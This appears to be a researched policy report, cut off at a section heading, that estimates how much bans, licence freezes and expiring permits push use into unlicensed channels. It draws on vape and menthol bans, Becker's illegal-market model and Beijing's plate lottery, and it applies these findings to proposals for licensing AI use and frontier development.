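# Does restricting a widely used technology push its use into unlicensed channels? Evidence and its bearing on AI licensing

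## What a restriction limits, and where use can go

Governments and suppliers both restrict technologies that people already depend on. An authority may stop issuing permits, let existing permits expire, or ban a product altogether. Some users then stop using the technology, some switch to a legal alternative, and some continue without permission. Economists and public-health researchers have measured these responses for goods such as cigarettes and carrier bags. The responses also matter for artificial intelligence (AI), because lawmakers in the United States have proposed licensing the most capable AI systems, and the usefulness of a licensing requirement depends partly on how many people would evade it.

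### Licences, freezes, expiry rules and bans

A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, such as driving a car. It can go by other names. The *Administrative Procedure Act* counts permits, certificates, approvals, registrations and charters as licences, along with any "other form of permission" from a US agency. In a looser sense, private suppliers also grant permission when they open an account for a customer and keep the right to close it.

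Under a licence freeze, existing licences stay valid but the authority issues no new ones, or only a fixed few. In August 2018, New York City froze for-hire vehicle licences, the class that covers Uber cars. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission told current licence holders in *Industry Notice #18-11* (2018) that the change would not affect them and that new licences would go only to wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The law set the pause at one year, according to the Commission's *February 2023 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2023). But the Commission reported that in February 2025 the wheelchair-accessible licence was still the only one on offer, apart from certain livery licences.

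An expiry rule ends a permission on a set date unless the holder renews it. According to Singapore's transport authority, LTA, a buyer must win a Certificate of Entitlement in a bidding round before registering a car, which covers 10 years of use. Owners can pay to renew the certificate for another 5 or 10 years. Those who let it lapse must deregister the car and dispose of it, according to LTA's *Certificate of Entitlement (COE) Renewal*.

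Under a ban, sellers have no licence to apply for. Since 1 June 2025, British businesses have not been allowed to sell or supply single-use vapes (disposable e-cigarettes). According to the government's guidance, *Single-use vapes ban*, the rule covers sales in shops and online, whether or not the vapes contain nicotine, but businesses can still sell reusable vapes.

These rules affect different people. A freeze affects only those who would have applied for a licence, because existing holders keep theirs. An expiry rule affects existing holders, but only when their licences expire, and a ban applies to everyone at once.

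### Four responses

A user who loses permission to use a technology can stop using it, switch to a legal substitute (another product or service that meets the same need), or turn to an unlicensed channel. An unlicensed channel is any way of obtaining or using the technology without the permission the rule requires. A user who expects the rule can also stock up before it takes effect.

The British ban on disposable vapes is a rare case where one survey covered all four. Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), a campaigning charity, commissioned the pollster YouGov to question 13,259 adults in February and March 2026, of whom 437 had mainly used disposables just before the ban. ASH's *Use of vapes and other novel tobacco and nicotine products among adults* (2026) reports that 30% of that group said they had stopped vaping in the three months after the ban and another 13% said they vaped less. Among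 those who carried on, 51% said they had switched to a reusable device, 30% said they could still get disposables, and 24% said they were using disposables they had stockpiled. These add up to more than 100%, so some people must have given more than one answer.

A year earlier, ASH had asked the equivalent group what they expected to do. 78% expected to switch to reusables, and 22% said they would try to get illicit vapes. The later answers showed less compliance with the law than these forecasts, but the two sets are hard to compare exactly because the 2025 questionnaire did not offer stockpiling as an option.

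People can stock up on permits as well as goods. For a time, New York also issued for-hire licences for electric vehicles. When a court decision ended this, the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission received thousands of applications in the days before it closed the list, and it did not finish processing the backlog until spring 2024. A rush like this delays a rule's effect, so continuing use will be higher if measured soon afterwards than if measured once the stock has run out.

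### The displacement share

The displacement share measures the move to unlicensed channels as the rise in unlicensed use divided by the fall in licensed use that the restriction caused. A share of zero means nobody who lost permission kept using the technology, and a share of 100% means everybody did.

ASH's answers allow a rough estimate of the displacement share for disposable vapes. Between 63% and 70% of the former disposable users went on vaping, depending on how one counts those who did not know, and 30% of these could still get disposables. That is about a fifth of the original group, and because lawful sales had ended altogether, it is also the displacement share, counted in people. The estimate ignores how much each person used and treats all disposables sold before the ban as lawful.

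It also relies on poll answers, which can be quite wrong. After Canada banned menthol cigarettes in 2017, 59% of menthol smokers switched to other cigarettes, 22% stopped smoking, and 20% said they still smoked menthol. *Smoking prevalence and purchasing of menthol cigarettes since the menthol flavour ban* reports that the last figure fell to 11% when researchers checked the brands these smokers named, so roughly half of the apparent evasion came from smokers who wrongly believed their cigarettes were menthol.

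The displacement share varies between goods, depending partly on the price elasticity of demand (the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one per cent).

### Use underground, total use and total harm

Critics of a restriction often conflate three claims: that some use moves to unlicensed channels, that total use does not fall, and that total harm rises. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it.

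Nearly any restriction on something popular pushes some use underground, but total use stays level only if unlicensed use replaces almost all the use that stopped or switched. *Bag leakage*, a study of Californian bans on plastic carrier bags, found that the bans eliminated 40 million pounds of carrier bags, while purchases of bin bags rose by 12 million pounds because people had been lining their bins with the free carrier bags. About 30 per cent of the plastic therefore came back. Bin bags are a legal substitute, but the same calculation applies to unlicensed use. Yu-Kai Huang, who worked on another study of the same effect, told Anthropocene, for *Plastic bag bans, fees can have unintended consequences* (2022), that the finding "doesn't mean that the regulations are bad".

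The apparent effect of a restriction also depends on what counts as use. According to ASH, the proportion of British adults who mainly used disposable vapes fell from 2.6% in 2025 to 0.8% in 2026, while the proportion who vaped at all barely changed, from 10.4% to 10.3%. The ban looks like a failure if the aim was to reduce adult vaping. But the government had said it wanted less litter and fewer children hooked on nicotine, and the adult total measures neither. A closer measure is the proportion of 11- to 17-year-old vapers who mainly use disposables, which fell from 42% to 13% in a year, according to ASH's *Disposable vape use falls sharply during the first year of the ban* (2026).

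Total harm can rise even while total use falls, if unlicensed use is more dangerous than the licensed use it replaces. In a hypothetical case, a technology has 1,000 licensed users, each doing one unit of harm. A restriction removes permission from 600 of them, and 240 of those continue unlicensed, each now doing three units of harm. The number of users falls from 1,000 to 640, but total harm rises from 1,000 units to 1,120.

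| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed users | 1,000 | 400 |
| Unlicensed users | 0 | 240 |
| All users | 1,000 | 640 |
| Harm from licensed use | 1,000 | 400 |
| Harm from unlicensed use | 0 | 720 |
| Total harm | 1,000 | 1,120 |

The displacement share is 240 divided by 600, or 40%. Use falls by 36% and harm rises by 12%. Harm would have stayed level if each unlicensed user did 2.5 times the harm of a licensed one, because 240 times 2.5 equals the 600 units that the restriction removed. This break-even multiple is always one divided by the displacement share, so it is 5 at a share of 20% and 1.25 at a share of 80%. The restriction does net damage when unlicensed use is more harmful than that.

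The example assumes that the other 360 people do no harm once they leave, which makes the restriction look better than it may be. Some of them will have moved to a legal substitute that is also harmful. Of the people who had mainly used disposable vapes, 13% told ASH that the ban had led them to smoke more, and smoking is much more dangerous than vaping. If 180 of the 360 took up a substitute half as harmful as the original, they would add 90 units of harm, and the break-even multiple would drop from 2.5 to about 2.1.

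### The missing comparison

A year after the vape ban, the tobacco company Philip Morris published a poll it had commissioned, which found that 34% of adult vapers still used disposables (Wholesale Manager, *Third of vapers still use illegal disposables one year after ban*, 2026). Scottish Grocer's *Disposable vape ban ‘a complete failure’ one year on* (2026) quotes one of the company's directors, who based the verdict in the headline on that finding. ASH put the figure at 8% of adult vapers, but it counted only people who *mainly* use disposables. Both organisations have a side in the argument. A bigger problem with the 34% is that there is no figure for the same question before the ban, and no estimate of what use would have been by 2026 without it.

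The amount of illegal trade is an especially poor measure of a restriction's effect. When a ban starts, every sale that continues becomes illegal, so illegal trade rises even if nine in ten customers stop buying. Measuring the effect requires an estimate of what use would have been without the restriction.

A second illustration shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. A town has 1,000 licensed users of a fast-growing technology, and no unlicensed ones, when it introduces a restriction. A year later it has 400 licensed and 480 unlicensed users. Compared with the year before, the town has lost 600 licensed users and gained 480 unlicensed ones, so the displacement share is 80% and total use is down 12%. But in a similar town with no restriction, use doubled over the same year, from 1,000 to 2,000. With that town as the baseline, the restriction removed 1,600 licensed users, the displacement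 share is 30%, and total use is 56% lower than it would have been.

Criminologists met this problem when they asked whether policing one district simply moves crime next door. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, proposed a weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) with the comparison built into it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* sets it out:

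WDQ = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) ÷ (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)

R is the crime count in the district where the police acted, D is the count in the surrounding area where crime might move, and C is the count in a comparison area. The small letters b and a mean before and after. If R is licensed use, D is unlicensed use and C is use in the unrestricted town, the second illustration gives 0.24 divided by −0.8, or −0.3. This is the same 30%, and the minus sign shows that unlicensed use rose as licensed use fell.

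Comparison groups are uncommon, but a study of the Dutch menthol ban had one. *Impact of the European Union's menthol cigarette ban on smoking cessation outcomes* followed 99 menthol smokers and 1,223 other smokers from before the ban to after it. Of the menthol smokers, 33% still smoked menthol as their usual brand, 40% had switched to ordinary cigarettes and 26.1% had quit. Of the other smokers, whose usual cigarettes were not banned, 14.1% had also quit. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the ban accounts for about 12 percentage points of the menthol smokers' 26.1% quit rate. Even then, the estimate is imprecise because the study had only 99 menthol smokers.

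The estimated effect of a ban also depends on when the count starts. British ministers announced in January 2024 that they would ban disposables. On the eve of the ban, the government claimed in *Single-use vapes banned from 1 June 2025* (2025) that shops and consumers had already begun to move away from them. The adult surveys are consistent with this: the share of adults who mainly used disposables fell from 3.1% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025, before any sale was unlawful. Counting from June 2025 leaves out any effect of the announcement, but counting from 2024 may attribute a change of fashion to the ban. A freeze is even harder to assess by comparing use before and after, because licensed use need not fall at all and the only loss is growth that would otherwise have happened.

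### Licensing AI use and licensing AI development

In public debate, the term "AI licensing" covers both rules on AI use and rules on frontier development, which restrict different people. Rules on use limit who may offer or obtain a finished service, while rules on frontier development limit who may train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

In June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. American customers lost access even though the order did not cover them, so licensed use fell by more than the order required. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks,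 according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish their users' nationality.

The most far-reaching proposal to restrict development is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that it would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive ability and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. The House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a compute threshold (an amount of training computation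 above which a legal duty applies), according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026) explains that companies would need one authorisation to develop or distribute such a model and another to deploy it. The bill remains in committee, and the Republican majority in Congress is unlikely to pass it.

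The Trump administration has taken the opposite position, at least on paper. Its executive order of 2 June 2026 does not allow any of its provisions to be read as authorizing mandatory licensing of AI models (National Law Review, *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, 2026), and it sets up a voluntary framework. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) nonetheless calls the administration's unpublished framework a "de facto" licensing system. Anthropic has proposed rules for both the release and the development of models. Its draft bill of October 2026 would let the government block a model's release or use, with a judge's approval, if there were an imminent risk of mass casualties or of more than a billion dollars in damage. The following month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model, and possibly a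 wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

Customers who lose an AI service can switch to a rival's service or to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. A developer that hosts its model can monitor use and revoke access, but it can do neither with downloaded copies, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out.

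Many people choose open-weight models for reasons unrelated to any restriction. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists privacy, offline use and less dependence on a few closed providers. An open-weight model counts as a legal substitute if the rule doesn't cover it, and as an unlicensed channel if it does. Stocking up on these models also differs from stocking up on vapes, because a downloaded model isn't used up.

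A laboratory without permission to train could stop, build a smaller model below the compute threshold, train without permission, or rush a training run through before the rule takes effect. Most of these options would require a great deal of computing power, which a person buying vapes or opening a chatbot account does not need.

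## Economic theory: when a ban shrinks a market and when it mainly raises costs

Suppliers who carry on after a ban have costs that lawful suppliers do not. They must hide the business, replace seized stock and allow for the risk of punishment. They pass these costs on to customers through a higher price, and some customers stop buying. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, worked out how far the price rises and how this affects the market. Their main example is illegal drugs, but they say the analysis applies to any good or service that a government tries to reduce by making its production illegal.

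### The price under a ban

The model has many competing suppliers, all with the same constant cost per unit. The illegal price then settles at:

P = (c + A)(1 + θ) + θF

Here c is the cost of supplying a unit lawfully, and A is the extra cost per unit of operating illegally, which includes avoiding detection, producing less efficiently and having no courts to enforce contracts. F is the penalty per unit for a supplier who is caught, and θ is the odds of capture, or the probability of capture divided by the probability of escape. A 20% chance of capture gives odds of 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25.

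Suppose c is 10, A is 2, F is 20 and the chance of capture is 20%, so the authorities seize one of every five units. The five units cost 12 each, or 60 in total, and the seized one brings a penalty of 20. Sales of the other four have to cover the full 80, so each sells for 20. The ban has doubled the price. Of the extra 10, avoidance accounts for 2, replacing seized stock for 3 and penalties for 5.

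A supplier who escapes capture makes 8 on each unit and one who is caught loses 32, which averages to zero. If the penalty doubles to 40, the price rises to 25 and a supplier who escapes makes 13, though average profit is still zero. Becker and colleagues argue that the profits of those who escape help explain how drug traffickers can afford to corrupt officials.

### Why elasticity matters

How far use falls depends on the price elasticity of demand. Demand is inelastic if a 1% price rise cuts the quantity bought by less than 1%, and elastic if the cut is larger. For small changes, the percentage change in spending equals the percentage change in price multiplied by one plus the elasticity. A 10% price rise therefore increases spending by about 5% at an elasticity of -0.5 and reduces it by about 5% at -1.5.

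For a price change as large as a doubling, the calculation requires the whole demand curve. If the elasticity is the same at every price, use after the ban equals use before it multiplied by (new price / old price)^elasticity. The table starts from 100 units of lawful use. In the last row, the chance of capture rises to one in three, while avoidance spending stays at 2 for simplicity.

| | Price | Use at -0.5 | Spending at -0.5 | Use at -1.5 | Spending at -1.5 |
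|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful market | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Ban, 20% chance of capture | 20 | 71 | 1,414 | 35 | 707 |
| Ban, 33% chance of capture | 28 | 60 | 1,673 | 21 | 598 |

The ban cuts use by 29% and raises spending by 41% if demand is inelastic, but cuts use by 65% and spending by 29% if demand is elastic. Suppliers make no profit on average, so customer spending also measures the resources the trade uses. Tougher enforcement therefore draws more resources into the illegal trade when demand is inelastic, even though the trade sells less.

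All use that survives a complete ban is unlicensed, so the displacement share in this example is 71% at an elasticity of -0.5 and 35% at -1.5. The ban would increase total harm if unlicensed use were more than 1.4 times as harmful as licensed use at the first elasticity, or more than 2.8 times as harmful at the second.

These figures assume that the ban affects users only through the price. Becker and colleagues also allow for a ban that deters users directly, for example through inconvenience or the risk of prosecution. If users would pay 5 a unit to avoid these, they respond as if the price were 25, although sellers still receive 20. At an elasticity of -0.5, use then falls by 37% and spending rises by 26% instead of 41%. Persuading people not to use the good has a similar advantage, since it lowers demand without raising suppliers' costs.

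### Which elasticity applies

Becker and colleagues say there are no reliable estimates of the price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs, because data on illegal prices and quantities are scarce. The estimates in the studies they cite centre on about -0.5 but vary widely. Theory also suggests that demand for addictive goods responds more to price in the long run than at first.

For AI, whether a rule shrinks the market or mainly raises costs depends on how much of the market it covers. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to AI models from many companies. It compared the prices companies charged to run the same open-weight model and found that when one company raised its price by 1%, its sales of that model fell by about 1.1%. The estimate is imprecise, so the true figure could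 be below 1%, and some of the response may come from OpenRouter's own software, which can pick a cheap supplier automatically.

Customers in that study could switch to another company running the same model. AI as a whole has fewer substitutes, and Demirer and colleagues expect demand for it to be substantially less elastic, at least in the short run. *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter traffic, also describes overall demand as inelastic, and hobbyists as much more sensitive to price than businesses that use AI for critical work.

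Demand for any one supplier or model should be elastic, so if a rule removes one, most customers should move to lawful rivals. Demand for AI as a whole would be less elastic. Under a rule that covers every capable model, Becker's model therefore implies that a larger share of use would move to unlicensed suppliers, and that those suppliers would earn more.

### When a ban is worth its cost

Cutting use is costly when demand is inelastic. In the lawful market above, with a price of 10 and an elasticity of -0.5, removing one unit of use deprives the user of something they valued at 10. It also requires a price rise that increases total spending by 10, all of which goes to suppliers' extra costs. Even if police and courts cost nothing, removing the unit is worthwhile only if its use would do more than 20 of harm to other people.

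At an elasticity of -1.5, the same reduction lowers the trade's costs by about 3.3, so the harm needs to exceed only 6.7. Becker and colleagues apply this reasoning to drugs. They conclude that, at a long-run elasticity of about -0.5, the war on drugs is worth fighting only if drug use harms others by more than twice its value to users. The calculation counts users' enjoyment as a benefit to society, an assumption many supporters of prohibition would dispute.

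Becker and colleagues also consider suppliers with different costs. The least efficient supplier still in business sets the price, so enforcement against that supplier raises the price and reduces use. Enforcement against the most efficient suppliers takes away their profits but may not change the price. They therefore recommend concentrating enforcement on smaller, younger and financially weaker suppliers, contrary to the usual instinct to target the biggest.

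### Taxing the good instead

A tax also raises the price, but the government collects the increase. Under the ban in the example, at an elasticity of -0.5, customers pay 1,414 for 71 units that lawful suppliers could provide for 707. The other 707 covers the costs of avoiding enforcement, seized stock and punishment. Becker and colleagues suggest making the good legal, taxing it at slightly less than 10 a unit and continuing to punish anyone who sells it untaxed. Untaxed sellers would still need to charge 20, so lawful sellers could undercut them. Use would stay at about 71 units, and the government would collect nearly 707.

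If the government made untaxed selling risky enough to cost 30 a unit, it could raise the tax further, to just under 20, which would cut use by about 42%. Reaching the same price through a ban would waste more resources with every increase, whereas most of the cost of the tax comes back as revenue. Becker and colleagues therefore conclude that the best tax on a good with inelastic demand can reduce use by more than the best-enforced ban.

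Their argument assumes that the government can punish untaxed sellers as severely as necessary. It also assumes that banning a good does little to reduce people's desire for it, though they admit the evidence on this is unclear. This second assumption matters a great deal. Suppose 30% of users would obey a ban whatever the price, and the other 70% respond to price as before. Use under the ban then falls to about 49 units instead of 71, and spending is roughly the same as before the ban. To reduce use as much, a tax would have to raise the price to about 41, four times the lawful cost, and the government would have to keep untaxed sellers from undercutting that price.

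Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argue in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* that limits on quantity can also be easier to enforce than taxes. One of their examples is the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Anyone who passes an open liquor shop on a Sunday can see the violation, whereas enforcing a higher tax on Sunday sales would require an inspector to go through the shop's accounts.

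Suppose, for illustration, that an inspector gains 10 from a conviction, proving a case costs 4, and finding an unpaid tax costs another 8. The inspector would enforce a ban, at a cost of 4, but not a tax, at a cost of 12. The ban also stops sales whose value exceeds the harm they do, but Glaeser and Shleifer think it can still be better than a tax that nobody enforces.

Becker and colleagues object that finding illegal production often takes a lot of public money, as with drugs. Both arguments can be right, because a shop has to be visible to attract customers and a drug laboratory does not. An unlicensed AI service that advertises to the public is more like the shop, while an open-weight model on a private computer is more like the laboratory.

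### A frozen number of licences

A licence freeze leaves lawful supply in place but stops it growing. Becker and colleagues did not analyse freezes, but their model implies when unlicensed supply will appear under one. As demand grows, buyers compete for the same licensed output and push its price above its cost. This difference is a scarcity premium, and it makes a licence valuable. Working without a licence becomes profitable once the premium exceeds the added cost plus the expected penalty. In the example, these total 10, the gap between the lawful cost of 10 and the illegal price of 20.

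Suppose a freeze holds licensed supply at 100 units while demand grows, and the elasticity is -0.5. The table shows what the condition implies.

| Use without the freeze | Price under the freeze | Licensed use | Unlicensed use | Displacement share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 14.4 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 200 | 20 | 100 | 41 | 41% |
| 400 | 20 | 100 | 183 | 61% |

Unlicensed supply begins when demand has grown by about 41%. After that, the price stops rising, because unlicensed suppliers will meet any further demand at a price of 20. The displacement share keeps climbing towards 71%, the figure for a complete ban. If the elasticity were -1.5, demand would have to grow by 183% before unlicensed supply became profitable. A freeze may therefore look well enforced for years because the premium is still too small to attract unlicensed suppliers, and an evaluation during those years would provide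 little evidence about what happens later.

The same comparison applies when users need the licence themselves, as with Beijing's rationed number plates. *Markets for Pollution Control when Firms Are Noncompliant* (Malik, 1990) studies tradable pollution permits. In the simplest version of its model, inspections are random and firms care only about average profit. A firm buys permits until the expected fine for one more unit of unpermitted pollution equals the price of a permit. If an inspector visits one firm in ten and the fine for the next tonne is 500, the expected fine is 50, and the firm will not pay 60 for a permit. Cheating reduces demand for permits, which usually lowers their price, though Malik finds that it can raise the price if holding more permits makes an inspection less likely.

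Better enforcement, by contrast, raises the permit price. Murphy and Stranlund (2004), in *Direct and Market Effects of Enforcing Emissions Trading Programs*, tested this in laboratory experiments in which people traded permits. More inspections or higher penalties reduced violations, but the higher permit price made cheating more attractive and cancelled part of the gain. A regulator who enforces the rules more strictly against one group may therefore push others to violate more. People who had to buy permits, as every newcomer must under a freeze, also violated more than the theory predicted, while people who started with permits to sell violated less.

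However, people do not always cheat when they would profit from it. In laboratory permit markets described by Stranlund (2008), violations were about as common as the standard model predicts when the incentive to cheat was weak, but less common than predicted when it was strong. If real users behave similarly, the scarcity-premium condition overestimates unlicensed use in the cases where it predicts the most.

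Rationing AI computation also raises the question of whether companies would comply. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a market in computing allowances and proves that rational companies following the scheme would use less computation than they would without it. The proof doesn't cover companies that find it cheaper not to comply.

A penalty too small to change a firm's behavior only raises its costs. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) finds this in an economic model where the government fines developers for keeping their AI models closed. Below a certain fine, the developer pays and keeps its AI model closed, so the fine reduces revenue without increasing openness. If the fine and the required degree of openness are both very high, the developer doesn't release the AI model at all.

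### Permissions that expire

Becker's model has no dates, so applying it to an expiry rule also takes some inference. If the price will rise from 10 to 20, buyers save money by stocking up beforehand as long as storage costs less than 10 a unit. Their stock then reduces unlicensed sales until it runs out. Buying a permit early helps only if the permit stays valid past the deadline.

Each time a licence expires, its holder can renew it, stop using the technology or carry on without a licence. Suppose carrying on unlicensed costs an extra 10 a year in precautions and expected penalties. At a renewal fee of 6, anyone who values the use at more than 6 renews. If the fee rises to 12, only people who value the use at less than 10 stop. Those who value it at between 10 and 12 can gain only by carrying on unlicensed, and those who value it at more than 12 would save 2 by doing so.

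Someone whose permission lapses already owns the equipment, so carrying on costs them less than starting would cost a newcomer. But the authority also knows who they are, which makes them more likely to be caught. Singapore removes the equipment by requiring owners to dispose of a car when its certificate lapses.

The timing of permit renewals can also lead firms to break the rules. Malik points out that if an authority sells permits only at periodic auctions, a firm that needs more may have to wait for the next auction. Until then it must cut back or operate without enough permits, even if another firm is willing to sell its permits.

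### Where digital goods differ

In Becker's model the illegal price is always higher than the lawful one, because lawful suppliers charge only what a unit costs them. This is rarely true of digital goods, because copying a film or a program costs almost nothing and the lawful price mainly pays for making the original. Suppose a lawful copy sells for 10 but costs 0.10 to deliver. An unlicensed seller who spends 1 on avoidance and faces a 2% chance of a penalty of 20 can charge about 1.53. The ban or licence fee then gives users a reason to leave the lawful market, and seizing copies achieves little because the seller can replace them at almost no cost.

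Sellers may also live in countries where the authorities cannot reach them, so they face almost no risk of capture and have little reason to spend money on avoiding it. Governments can still inconvenience users, for example by blocking a website so that it is harder to find. In the model, this works only to the extent that the inconvenience outweighs what users save.

AI models fit the original economic model better than films do, because running them takes expensive hardware. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) found that companies running two versions of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, appeared to charge less than twice the cost of renting the chips. Someone who runs a downloaded model without permission avoids the cost of developing it but still has to pay for computing. Someone who resells access to a closed model instead risks having the developer cut off the account.

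AI customers also care about more than price. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar scores on tests of ability, yet by December 2025 they handled only about a quarter of the traffic on OpenRouter. The test scores may miss real differences in quality, or customers may worry about privacy and support. Many customers were already paying roughly ten times as much for closed models, so if those models were banned, some might be willing to pay an unlicensed seller even if a cheap legal substitute were available.

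## Studies of permit markets: frozen and expiring licences

Permit rules leave better records than most bans, because the authority knows how many permits it has issued. Researchers have used such records in Beijing, where a lottery has rationed new car number plates since January 2011.

### Beijing's lottery

Beijing introduced its licence-plate lottery to slow the growth of traffic and pollution. Only cars with a Beijing plate can drive freely in the city. The 2011 quota was about 260,000 plates, compared with 700,000 new cars sold in 2010. Winners could not transfer their plates. About one applicant in ten won a plate in the first monthly draw, but by 2012 the average was one in fifty. In 2014 the city cut the annual quota to 150,000, according to South China Morning Post's *Beijing licence plates fetch twice the price of the car*.

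People soon began trading plates illegally. For *The Black Market for Beijing License Plates*, Daljord, Hu and colleagues (2019) collected Chinese news reports from 2011 and 2012. In these reports, the rent for a plate was most often 500 to 1,000 yuan a month and most purchase prices were between 70,000 and 120,000 yuan, while the average monthly wage was about 5,000 yuan. Some of the plates came from lottery winners and others from corrupt officials. In 2015 a court sentenced a former head of the city's traffic management bureau to life in prison for selling plates, according to a summary the researchers wrote for VoxChina.

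### How the researchers inferred the hidden trade

Nobody records illegal plate sales, so Daljord and colleagues looked for signs of them in the cars people bought. A fair lottery picks winners at random, so if the winners keep their plates, fewer cars are sold but the mix of cheap and expensive ones stays the same. The mix changes if some winners sell their plates to richer people, who tend to buy more expensive cars.

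The average price of a new car in Beijing rose by 23% after the lottery began, against about 7% in Tianjin and Shijiazhuang, two nearby cities that did not ration plates at the time. The same models cost virtually the same in 2011 as in 2010, so dealers had not raised their prices. Tianjin's average price also jumped when it began auctioning some of its plates in 2014, which fits the idea that plates in Beijing were going to richer buyers.

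The average car price doesn't show how many plates changed hands, because a few luxury cars could raise it as much as many mid-priced ones. Daljord and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of prices before and after the quota. They illustrate the method with a hypothetical city where cars cost either 1 or 2 and the quota cuts sales from eight cars to four.

| | Cars sold at price 1 | Cars sold at price 2 |
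|---|---|---|
| Before the lottery | 6 | 2 |
| After, if winners keep their plates | 3 | 1 |
| After, actual sales | 1 | 3 |

At least two of the four plates must have passed from people who wanted the cheap car to people who wanted the expensive one, so at least 50% of the plates were traded. Adding up the gains in market share gives the same minimum, because the only gain is the expensive car's, from 25% of sales to 75%.

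Chance produces small differences in real sales data, so the researchers ignored shifts of less than 10,000 yuan. This left a shift of 14.4% in Beijing. Rising incomes or changing tastes could explain part of it, but these would probably have affected Tianjin too, where the shift was 2.8%. Subtracting Tianjin's shift from Beijing's gives 11.6%, and the paper's main estimate is that people illegally traded at least 11% of the quota.

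The figure is a lower bound because the method detects a trade only if the buyer chose a different car from the one the seller would have bought. It misses a trade between two people who both wanted a Ford Focus, for example, so the sales data are consistent with every plate in Beijing having been traded.

The bound still depends on the assumption that rationing did not change what people wanted to buy. Daljord and colleagues note that winners might instead feel lucky and celebrate with a better car, and say their data cannot test this directly. New underground lines also opened just before the lottery began and may have drawn poorer households away from buying cars, although car prices did not jump when the city opened more lines in later years. The paper's proof that the estimate is a lower bound also requires a stricter comparison, between shifts of more than 20,000 yuan in Beijing and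 shifts of more than 10,000 yuan in Tianjin. Using the paper's figures, this comparison gives about 9% instead of 11%.

### What held the trade back

Far more people had reason to trade than apparently did. Daljord and colleagues modelled the illegal market using estimates from Li's *Better Lucky Than Rich?* (2018) of what households would pay for a plate. In this model, about 62% of plates would have changed hands if trading had been free of cost and risk, because most winners valued their plate less than some of the losers did.

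The model treats whatever deterred the remaining trades as a cost that buyer and seller share equally. If people traded only 11% of plates, the price would be 105,000 yuan and each side would bear a cost of 100,000 yuan. The least eager buyer still in the market would value a plate at 205,000 yuan, and the least eager seller at 5,000.

| Share of plates traded | Price (yuan) | Cost to each side (yuan) | Net gain from trade (billion yuan) | Share of gains lost to costs |
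|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 105,000 | 100,000 | 1.3 | 82% |
| 27% | 73,000 | 59,000 | 5.3 | 61% |
| 62% | 59,000 | 0 | 18.8 | 0% |

To narrow the range, the researchers assumed that plates sold for at least 73,000 yuan, the value of 20 years' rent at the low end of reported prices. Under that assumption, trade could not have exceeded 27% of the quota. It also gives their main result, that costs took up between 61% and 82% of the gains from the trades that took place. They acknowledge that the price floor is based on a few news reports.

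The costs include legal risk and any guilt people felt about breaking the rules. The legal risk arose because the car had to be registered to the owner of the plate, who could be liable for the driver's accidents. Newspapers described enforcement as lax, but the estimates suggest that the ban on transfers deterred most of the trades people would otherwise have made. The scarcity of plates made illegal trade profitable, which is the condition for unlicensed supply under a freeze, but the added costs kept that trade fairly small.

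### Whether the cap limited cars

The illegal trade in plates did not push new registrations above the quota, because a plate that changes hands still counts towards the quota and allows only one car on the road, whoever drives it. New registrations fell to the quota as soon as the lottery began.

The displacement share was also low. This estimate assumes that sales would have stayed at 700,000 without the lottery. If people traded 11% of plates, about 29,000 people drove on someone else's plate, while the number of buyers with their own plate fell by about 469,000, so the displacement share is 6%. The share rises to 14% if they traded 27%. Neither figure includes people who drove in the city without any valid plate, because they would not appear in these data.

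More people avoided the lottery legally, by registering a car in a neighbouring city and driving it in Beijing on short-term permits, which did not cover the centre during rush hour. In *Measuring policy leakage of Beijing's car ownership restriction*, Zheng, Moody and colleagues (2021) estimated how many people did this. They combined data from cities the policy had not affected to estimate what car sales in each nearby city would have been without it. They attribute 443,000 extra sales within 500 km of Beijing between 2011 and 2013 to the lottery, and calculate that 35–40% of the car growth it was meant to prevent moved to these cities. The lottery therefore still reduced car growth across the region, but by much less than Beijing's registrations suggest.

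This result also raises a doubt about the plate study. If people who wanted cheaper cars were more willing than other buyers to register them elsewhere, Beijing's sales would have shifted towards expensive cars even without illegal trade. Tianjin, the comparison city, is about 130 km away and may have received some of these cars.

### Selling permits instead of drawing lots

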